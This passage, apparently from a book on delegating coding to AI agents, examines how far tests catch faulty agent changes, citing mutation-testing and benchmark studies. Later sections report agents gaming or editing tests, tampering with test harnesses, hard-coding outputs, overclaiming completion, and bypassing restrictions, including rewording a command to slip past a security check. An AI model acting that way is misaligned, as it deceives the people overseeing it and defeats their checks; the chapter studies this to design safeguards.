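Rahman and colleagues applied a form of mutation testing to eleven open-source Java libraries. Their tool forced each branch decision to go the other way, then reran only the tests that had reached it. It counted a branch outcome as checked if the change made a previously passing test fail. The tests covered 64.1% of the 51,382 outcomes. Of those covered, 18.2% could be reversed without any test failing, ranging from 5.4% to 25.0% by project. Even a third of the methods with every outcome covered had at least one unchecked outcome.

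The researchers examined 22 of the gaps by hand and found that 13 were real. Eleven of those needed a new input and two needed a stronger assertion. In another eight, reversing the decision made no difference to any result that mattered, and the last one came from the way the tool took its measurements. If this small sample is typical, the share of covered outcomes with a real gap is closer to 11% than 18%.

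Another experiment switched off the assertions in each suite while still running the same code. In Commons CLI, the share of other injected faults that the tests caught fell from 90.6% to 48.6%, with no change in coverage. Most of the faults still caught made the program crash. Assertions matter most for faults that don't cause a crash, such as a wrong delivery fee.

These libraries have mature test suites. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests of ten newer projects, all popular open-source agent systems and several of them coding agents. It measured coverage for each whole project but injected faults only into the code that depends on the language model's output, on average 22% of the lines.

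| System | Line coverage, whole project | Branch coverage, whole project | Line coverage, code that depends on model output | Mutation score, same code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 71.98% | 61.26% | 92.83% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 57.33% | 48.59% | 68.14% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | 59.74% | 51.29% | 56.73% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | 66.65% | 49.93% | 54.91% | 41.66% |
| Aider | 58.65% | 49.21% | 53.87% | 35.10% |
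| Browser Use | 37.51% | 25.75% | 28.30% | 25.23% |
| SWE-agent | 58.51% | 40.86% | 44.81% | 24.11% |
| PR-Agent | 37.88% | 27.58% | 27.09% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | 25.75% | 10.29% | 10.67% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 20.82% | 3.61% | 5.39% | 3.58% |
| Average | 49.48% | 36.84% | 44.27% | 33.60% |

On average, tests left just over half of the lines unrun and missed about two thirds of the faults injected into the model-dependent code. About 38% of those faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without failing. By these averages, tests caught slightly more than half of the faults they reached. Projects with similar coverage can also differ widely in how many faults their tests catch. OpenClaw's and Aider's coverage of this code differs by less than three percentage points, but OpenClaw's tests catch 53% of the injected faults and Aider's catch 35%.

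Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decisions in the model-dependent code. Tests tried every outcome for 38% of the decisions about handling the model's commands, but for only 18% of those about recovering from errors and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's work. Command formats have explicit rules, so valid test inputs are easy to construct, whereas an error halfway through a long task is hard to recreate. Kimi Code does best partly because its developers built reusable stand-ins for the model and the services around it. When the researchers generated tests for the missing outcomes, they found 122 bugs in the latest versions, 88 of them previously unreported.

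Ten agent systems are a narrow sample, and they are young projects whose main component is unpredictable. Tests may be far better in a bank's payment system and worse in many private projects.

Agents now add many tests, which can raise coverage without checking much. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes that five coding agents made to test files between December 2024 and July 2025. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained weak assertions or none. This figure overstates the problem, since an edited file may already have contained good assertions. In newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Both products have changed a great deal since, but the range shows that the number of test files is a poor measure of how much they check.

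### What to measure before delegating

A team needs these figures for the code that the agent will change and the code that depends on it. A project-wide average can mislead because gaps tend to be concentrated in a few places. In seven of the eleven Java libraries that Rahman and colleagues studied, five or fewer classes held half of the unchecked outcomes. An agent working in one of those classes would have much less protection than the average suggests.

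Coverage takes little effort to measure, so it comes first. Tests can't catch a mistake on a line they never run, so someone should write tests for any such line in the affected code or read any change to it. The next step is to mutate the code that the tests do run. If the affected files yield 200 mutants and the tests that reach each one take two seconds, the whole job takes less than seven minutes, which is short compared with the day's work being delegated.

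The surviving mutants are more useful than the score because each one points to something the team can fix. For 53% of the survivors in the Java study, no test gave an input that made the program take a different path. Stronger assertions would not have killed these. The two survivors in the fee example needed a $50 order for the same reason. Other survivors change what happens during a test and may need a better assertion. Agents can help, and Meta already has a system that creates mutants of a chosen kind and writes tests to kill them.

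It is best to measure the test suite before the agent starts, because afterwards it may include the agent's own tests, which can repeat the agent's mistakes and still kill many mutants.

How many surviving mutants a team can accept depends on *C*, the cost of a mistake. In a sample agreement that Sion and April drew up for software built by agents, the tests must kill every mutant of the checks that decide who may read a document. A page that only displays past orders could have a looser standard.

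The mutation score is the best estimate of *d* most teams can get, but only for small coding mistakes. Equivalent mutants make it too low, and bugs that resemble no mutant make it too high. A high score for a payroll module is good evidence that the tests would catch a reversed condition or a deleted line. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch a misreading of the overtime rules, so someone should still read any change to how the module calculates pay.

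## Changes that pass the tests and are still unacceptable

An agent can unintentionally write a bad change that passes the tests. Mutation testing estimates how often that might happen by deliberately adding faults to the code. Researchers have also looked for problems in changes that passed real projects' tests. Some gave wrong answers, and others worked but were insecure or so untidy that the projects' maintainers would have rejected them.

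### The same problem before language models

Before language models could write useful code, researchers built systems that repaired programs by trial and error. One of these, GenProg, made edited copies of a faulty program and ran the tests on them until one passed. Researchers call a patch that passes the tests "plausible", and call it "correct" only if it makes the program do what it should. A plausible but incorrect patch has overfitted, meaning that it fits the tests but not the requirement behind them.

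*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about overfitting to two studies from 2015. Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier work had counted as successes. Some had been counted only because the scripts around the tests accepted weak signs of success, and they failed once the tests ran as intended. When the faulty program was the PHP language itself, the patched copy of PHP was used in judging its own tests. Other patches passed the tests but broke things the program was supposed to do. Smith and colleagues repaired small programs using one set of tests and checked the results with another, independently written set. Stronger tests during the repair led to better results on the second set. Patches by novice programmers also overfitted.

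Long and Rinard later found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a system that accepted an early patch that passed could do worse when it had more patches to choose from. Those ratios don't carry over to today's agents, which read the bug report and the code before editing. But an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass also has more chances to produce a wrong patch that passes.

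### Wrong behaviour that the tests accept

Most of the modern evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks, each taken from a pull request that resolved an issue in one of 12 Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. When the agent finishes, the scoring program adds and runs the tests from the original pull request. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and must now pass, which shows that the reported problem is gone. Others passed before and must still pass, which guards against regressions. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks left after developers hired by OpenAI filtered out unsuitable ones.

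SWE-bench's scoring program runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on passing patches from three tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' own fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were incorrect.

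One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, creating an ordinary point failed with an error that wrongly said its coordinates were imaginary. A tool switched off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the false error, but it also let SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates, and no test covered that case.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two steps and applied them to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. They first generated tests for lines related to the fix that no existing test had run. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to reject any that still passed. These wrong fixes are like mutants, but they can reflect a misunderstanding of the task as well as an altered symbol. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches,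 or 19.8%. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converted the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. They would fail if the password were a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another Django example. The code that turns web addresses into links depends on a function that makes text safe to display, but the tests check the function and not the link code. A patch can therefore fix the function, leave the link code wrong, and still pass.

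These results give a rough estimate of *d*, the share of wrong changes that tests catch. The leading agent failed the original tests on 21.2% of the tasks, and the stronger tests rejected its patches on another 16.6%. If all of those patches were wrong, the original tests caught 21.2 of every 37.8, or 56%. For the next three agents on the leaderboard, the figure is between 60% and 65%. For the three tools that Wang and colleagues studied, it is about 87%, but they counted only errors they were sure of, and the tools were older and failed more often.

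The lower figures may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues warn that added tests can reject valid alternatives as well as wrong patches, although Yu and colleagues tried to loosen any test that required one particular solution. A team would also normally run its whole test suite. But each SWE-bench task includes at least one test that exposes the problem the agent has to fix, and a team that delegates a new task often has no such test.

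### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Pro is a newer collection of longer, more realistic tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. A separate review by five experienced engineers, who each examined every flagged task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

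Some of the broken tasks have low-coverage tests, which pass incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Other tasks have overly strict tests, which fail correct work because they require details missing from the task, such as the exact wording of an error message. Vague or misleading instructions can also make an agent fail, because it cannot know what the hidden tests require. Scores can therefore be too high on some tasks and too low on others. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

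The two-number model of delegation assumed that correct changes always pass. Suppose the tests reject one correct change in ten, with *p* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.5. Out of 1,000 changes, the team accepts 720 correct ones and 100 wrong ones, and rejects 80 correct ones. The number wrong per 1,000 accepted rises from 111 to 122. In practice, the agent would probably see the failure and rewrite correct code until it matched an irrelevant detail in the test.

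*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found both faults in code that agents wrote for the compiler toolkit LLVM. The researchers asked agents to add optimizations, rules that replace a few instructions with faster ones that do the same job. They gave each agent three attempts at each of 19 tasks from LLVM's recent history. Besides running LLVM's own tests, they generated up to 1,000 variations on the test inputs for each task. One tool then checked mathematically whether the optimized code still did the same thing, and another estimated its speed.

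Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 passed LLVM's tests in 14 of its 57 attempts. It also did at least as well as the human patch on every variation in 14 attempts, though not the same 14. On one task, all three attempts passed the tests and none matched the human patch. The agent's code repeated a comparison whose result was already available, and LLVM's tests included no case where this mattered. On another task, agents simplified a calculation to the constant zero, which was correct and faster than the developers' version. This failed LLVM's tests because they compare the output text with an expected text. The researchers proposed the improvement to LLVM, and the project accepted it.

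The human patches weren't perfect either. On 9 of the 19 tasks, they made the code slower for some of the variations.

### Working code that maintainers would not merge

Code can work correctly and still be hard to read, badly documented or inconsistent with the rest of a project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this in its August 2025 *Research Update*. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, four of which had passed, and found that none of the 15 was ready to merge. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original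 developers spent on an average task.

Four patches are a small sample, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. This suggests that much of a merge decision is taste, or that standards have changed. Even after METR adjusted for this 68% rate, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to broken code elsewhere and failure to solve the original problem.

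METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. However, an agent also gets no reviewer feedback when nobody reads its changes, so in this respect the study resembles that kind of delegation quite closely.

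Untidy code matters more once somebody has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 problems divided into 196 stages. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. At each stage the agent continues from its own earlier code, with no record of the previous conversation, and hidden tests check both new and old features. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

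The study also measured "structural erosion", the tendency of code to collect in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the online shop has one function with a complexity of 12 and 49 lines, so its mass is 12 × √49 = 84. It also has three small functions, each with a complexity of 2, 16 lines and a mass of 8. Erosion is then 84 out of 108, or 78%. If an agent adds each new delivery rule to the big function, erosion rises even if every charge is correct.

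Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of wordy or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects, and it got worse faster. Instructions to write clean code made the agents' code cleaner at first but did not slow its decline. This supports Cooper's worry that hundreds of individually acceptable changes can together degrade a code base.

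The evidence that the decay caused later failures is weaker. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and the pass rate on tests of explicitly requested features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, but later stages may simply have been harder. Most of this code also failed at least one hidden test, so the results don't describe only code that passes. There are signs of improvement between models, since GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had average erosion of about 50%, while the other 13 ranged from 64% to 76%.

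### Insecure code that works

Most tests check what happens when people use a program as intended, so they can miss flaws that an attacker could exploit with unintended inputs. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, had seven agent systems write or repair security-sensitive Python code. Of 1,030 runs, 170 produced code that passed the available functional checks but had a security flaw that a person confirmed. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48% of these cases, added one that was too weak in 21%, and introduced a new vulnerability in 31%.

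In one task, a program built a system command from text supplied by a user, so an attacker could add a second command and the computer would run it. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. Some of the systems had a second agent as a reviewer, but in the confirmed cases this didn't stop the flaw either.

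All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate of one run in six is weak evidence about current agents. The researchers also checked by hand only the code that automated tools had flagged, and may have missed other flaws. Whichever model writes the code, though, it can pass its tests and still be insecure, because a test with only harmless inputs gives the same result for the secure and insecure versions of a program.

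### Agents that misread a pass

An agent usually ends its work with a report, in which it can claim more than the tests justify. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks by two small open models. One task was to fix flushing in Django. Programs often hold output in memory and send it in batches, and a flush sends whatever is waiting. Django wraps a program's output in its own object, and flushing that object had no effect.

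One model, Qwen3-Coder, made Django flush after every write but left the flush request doing nothing. The official test writes some text, requests a flush, writes more text, and then asserts that a flush has happened, so the writes alone were enough to pass it. The model reported the problem as fixed, although the operation in the bug report still didn't work. Its patch also made Django crash with outputs that can't flush, which had worked before. The other model, Devstral, solved the task correctly and also passed.

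In another case, Devstral broke a function that the test program needed in order to start. Neither of the requested tests ran, yet the agent declared the bug fixed.

Gao also gave models records of completed checks and asked what the checks established. All 122 verdicts the models gave were right, but 16 of the answers misstated facts and 11 claimed more than the check covered. Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes, and Gao didn't estimate how common they are in ordinary work. A team can avoid relying on the agent's account by taking results directly from the server that runs the tests and confirming that the expected number of tests ran.

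### Harm done during the work

Tests run on the code an agent produces, so they can't show what else it did while working. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude took actions on real systems that it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form on a live website or getting around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

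These weren't all coding tasks, but coding agents run commands and often have access to networks and passwords. An agent fixing the shop's delivery function might test its work on the live system and charge real customers. The finished function could still be correct and pass every test, and reading the change wouldn't reveal the charges. The rule that compares the cost of reading with the expected loss therefore doesn't cover this risk. A team has to limit what the agent can access, as the operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study did, and keep a record of its commands.

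### Which gaps more tests would close

More tests would help wherever someone can state the right result in advance. A numeric password, a point with an imaginary coordinate and a flush request with no writes around it would each take only a few lines to test. As with Karpathy's payment bug, the hard part is thinking of these cases. Tests can also measure speed, as in the LLVM study. But tests that are too strict need rewriting, and adding more like them would reject more correct work.

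Security is harder to test because the list of possible attacks is endless. A team can test for known attacks, such as a command hidden in a user's text, and scan the code for dangerous calls. These checks can miss attacks nobody has thought of, so code that handles passwords or payments still needs expert review.

Tests of behaviour do little to ensure that code is well structured. A team could make the build fail when any function's complexity exceeds 10, but an agent could comply by splitting one confusing function into five confusing ones. Deciding whether the code suits the project still takes judgement, even if an AI reviewer does some of the judging.

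The audits found that 11% to 20% of passing patches behaved wrongly in ways that better tests could detect, and METR's study found that maintainers would have rejected about half. If these figures are comparable, better tests would remove roughly a fifth to two fifths of the passing changes that maintainers would reject. This estimate is rough because the studies used different patches and maintainers would not have noticed every wrong behaviour.

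## Agents that special-case or edit the tests

A programmer's honest mistakes don't depend on what the tests check. Someone who types `>` instead of `>=` isn't thinking about whether any test tries an order of exactly $50, so a suite that has caught most such mistakes in the past will probably keep catching them. But an agent sees each failure and keeps editing until none is left, so the same suite is a weaker check on the agent than on the programmer, even if the agent never tries to cheat.

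### How pressure to pass weakens a suite

Retrying alone can let more wrong changes through. In the earlier model, if an agent gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right and the tests catch 95% of its wrong changes, 10 wrong changes get through. If the agent instead makes up to ten different wrong attempts at each task it can't do, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that the tests reject all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 80 wrong changes get through. The number of wrong changes per 1,000 accepted rises from 12 to 91. This probably exaggerates the effect, since an agent's successive attempts at a task tend to resemble one another.

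A failure also shows the agent what answer would pass the test. If the delivery function fails on an $80 order, the agent can work out the shop's rule, or it can special-case the test by making the function return 0 for an order of exactly $80. Adding more examples that the agent can see gives little protection, because the agent can special-case each one.

Training can reward special-casing. Reinforcement learning, the practice Karpathy describes, rewards all attempts that pass the tests equally, and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in them. If 5 attempts in 100 solve a hard task and another 10 pass by special-casing its tests, two thirds of the rewarded attempts teach the model to special-case.

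In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reports training one of its models on test results and then trying it on three versions of SWE-bench. In 28.57% of attempts the model passed but took a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, and in 40.22% it passed without one. The team then repeated the training with a monitor that penalised these shortcuts. Passes with a shortcut fell to 0.56% and clean passes rose to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a laboratory that looked only at test results would have preferred the worse model. The team used the same monitor for the penalties and the final count, so any shortcut it doesn't recognise would still count as clean.

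### What the agents do

The Qwen Team sorts suspicious behaviour into seven kinds. The table shows how often each kind occurred in one model's attempts at its training tasks, and how often the attempts containing it passed. Of all attempts, 59.99% passed.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Fits the code to the particular cases in the tests it can see | 30.00% | 51.62% |
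| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses changes by guessing how a grader will score them | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes the machinery that selects and runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| External fix lookup | Searches outside the project for discussion of the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
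| Solution artifact retrieval | Fetches the finished fix itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Weakens, skips or rewrites tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

These figures overstate cheating because the categories include some normal work, such as reading a project's history, which engineers often do. One of the team's examples of test-oracle tampering is an agent that was told not to change the tests and then wrote a separate new test to reproduce a bug.

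Only the two behaviours that involve finding an existing fix outside the project were associated with an above-average pass rate. These behaviours matter a great deal for benchmarks, but much less for a team that wants a feature nobody has written. Attempts that tampered with tests or test machinery passed less often than the rest. The Qwen Team attributes this to precautions it had already taken in the training environment. Another possible reason is that agents tamper mainly when they are stuck.

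Agents can also leave stubs, which are placeholder functions that don't do their job. The tests still pass if none of them calls the stub, or if they check only that it returns something. A stub does little harm if the agent mentions it, but a lot if the agent reports the work as finished. The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, led to disputes over both stubbed functions and changes to tests.

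### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

It is often hard to tell from the code whether an agent gamed a test or wrote an honest patch that passes but is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks with no honest solution. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task description. In one version, one expected value is wrong, and in the other, the tests require two incompatible results. The researchers discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the real fix or an empty change could pass.

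The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The instructions were to put the description first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so every pass was a violation. When the SWE-bench tests required incompatible results, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. When a single expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the short puzzles.

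Some of those violations are easier to excuse than others. In many projects an existing test is a better guide to the requirement than a hastily written request, so an agent that follows a test with one odd value may be making a reasonable guess, although the instructions here ruled that out. That excuse doesn't apply when the tests contradict each other.

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, several of which did not change the test files.

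These rates apply only when an agent cannot pass the tests honestly. If one task in 50 had a test that contradicted the request, an agent with GPT-5's 54% rate would game the tests on about 11 of every 1,000 tasks. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are best read as a record of how older models behaved.

### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents tasks that did have honest solutions. The agents had to build 30 programs, ranging from a parser with about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables,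 grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test might do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the researchers' own version passes both sets. They define the gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

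Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out results varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under all three ways of organising its repeated attempts. Gaps were larger for weaker models, and further rounds of work did not reliably close them. This seems to conflict with *ImpossibleBench*, where more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks there had no honest way to pass, and a more capable model is better at finding a dishonest one. On a SpecBench task, it is more likely to find the honest solution.

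The gap also grows with program size. For each tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points (28 in the abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap for a given program.

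Zhao and colleagues argue that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. The benchmark's design probably adds to the effect, because the long tasks have about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 against 53. Part of the trend may therefore reflect only sparser testing of the larger programs.

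Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores "reward hacking", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the right outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software that chose between versions selected the lookup version because it scored higher on the visible tests. Most other failures came from features that didn't work together or from neglected edge cases. Both deliberate exploits and ordinary failures mislead someone who accepts the code unread, but telling an agent not to cheat won't fix a poor design.

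Adding visible tests had mixed effects. When the researchers added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks.

The researchers also tested the C compiler that Carlini's agents had written under his supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The agents had developed it against a large suite of valid C programs, so they had no tests showing that it accepted invalid ones. About half of the held-out tests came from that same suite, which the compiler already passed. Without them, its held-out pass rate drops to about two thirds.

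### Whether the rates are falling

Recent system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model before release, suggest that gaming has become less common. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when its instructions warned against it. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts successful cheating in training environments "at or near the lowest rates of any recent model". This model was also less likely than its predecessors to claim it had finished work that it hadn't. Its rate of using leaked answers without telling the user was similar to that of most earlier models, though much lower than that of Claude Opus 5.

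OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, shows a larger drop. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another evaluation, the models faced extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier target planted outside the assigned task. Sol made a serious attempt on the planted target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases. The exercises had no test suite, so they are only indirect evidence about test gaming. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate doesn't show that it would respect every boundary elsewhere. On mostly low-stakes workplace tasks, Astra worked around a restriction in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol.

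Developers designed and ran most of these evaluations themselves, and an outside result from June conflicts with their findings. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks and reported a record level of cheating for that benchmark. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal incriminating information, so low rates of cheating are more convincing when evaluators check what a model did than when they read what it wrote about its plans. On balance, deliberate gaming seems to be falling, but the evaluations differ too much to say how fast.

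### When a test should change

If the shop raises its free-delivery limit from $50 to $60, a test that expects free delivery at $50 has to change. An agent that refused to change it would fail at the task. Microsoft used GitHub's Copilot agent for ten months on dotnet/runtime, the code base at the centre of its .NET programming platform. The agent touched at least one test file in 56% of its merged pull requests, compared with 38% for people. Many of these changes were probably new tests, which nobody would want to forbid.

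A test can also be wrong. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, found that an agent had decided seven times during a single build that a test was wrong, and had rewritten it each time. In one case he describes, a test was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but it never triggered the race. He points out that a failure proves only that something is wrong, and that the agent can be mistaken about whether the fault is in the test or the code. The agent had just written the tests in his example, but an existing test deserves more caution because it may record somebody else's decision.

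Microsoft's pull request 120638 shows how much a reviewer can learn from such a test. It concerned regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. `^` marks the start of the text and `*` means "any number of times", so `^*` makes little sense, but .NET accepted it. Someone had proposed making it an error. The agent made the change neatly and updated the tests that now failed. From those updates, the reviewer saw that the old tests recorded a deliberate design decision. He closed the pull request and the proposal, and estimated that the agent had saved him several hours of investigation.

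The agent had done nothing wrong, because the proposal required changing the tests. But if the team had merged its work without reading it, the software would have lost an intended behaviour and still passed the test suite.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection is to stop the agent from editing existing tests, as Anthropic recommends during bug fixes. Zhong and colleagues found read-only tests particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents still did well on ordinary tasks with read-only tests. But read-only tests don't prevent special-casing. The protection should also cover the infrastructure that runs the tests, which the agents in *The Verification Horizon* tampered with more than twice as often as the tests.

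The agent also must not be able to remove the protection. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored. In one case, a faulty security check was blocking the model's commands, and the model reworded a command so that the check wouldn't recognise it. Another safeguard stopped the command. The main drawback of read-only tests is delay when a requirement really has changed. A team can reduce this delay by letting agents add new tests freely but requiring approval before they change old ones.

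Hiding the tests reduced violations in *ImpossibleBench* to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests as a guide. A team can avoid this by giving the agent one visible suite to work with and keeping a separate held-out suite for the final check. Evidence is mixed on how much the held-out suite adds. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests only slightly improved detection of gaming on LiveCodeBench problems, while an AI judge did very well in clear cases. SpecBench's held-out tests revealed far more, probably because they checked combinations of features that the visible tests left out. Held-out tests also take work to write, and they lose their value if the team keeps telling the agent which ones failed.

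A person can also review changes to tests separately from the rest of the work. Pull request 120638 shows the benefit, though it is only one case. Reading every line of test code would take a lot of time, since tests made up 65.7% of the lines added in the agent's merged pull requests to dotnet/runtime. Reviewing only the old tests that the agent has deleted, skipped or altered is faster. AI reviewers cannot yet fully replace human ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of the violations on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to the work that teams want to delegate.

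The easiest safeguard is to let the agent say that it can't do the task. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's violation rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The agents' success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. The wording of the prompt also matters. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a prompt that included an instruction to stop if the tests looked wrong, but o3 still cheated on 33% with the stricter prompt.

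In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) also found that written rules against gaming worked well on a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, though they expect such rules to become less effective over long sessions. Asking an agent to review its own work is less dependable. In an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents trying to speed up programs or improve algorithms sometimes raised their visible score without any real gain. Having the agents review each apparent improvement cut the rate of these false gains from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

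### Whether gaming makes tests matter less

Gaming the tests lowers *d*, the share of wrong changes they catch, so a passing suite is weaker evidence than it would be for a programmer's honest work. This tightens the limit on delegation and makes the quality and independence of the tests more important.

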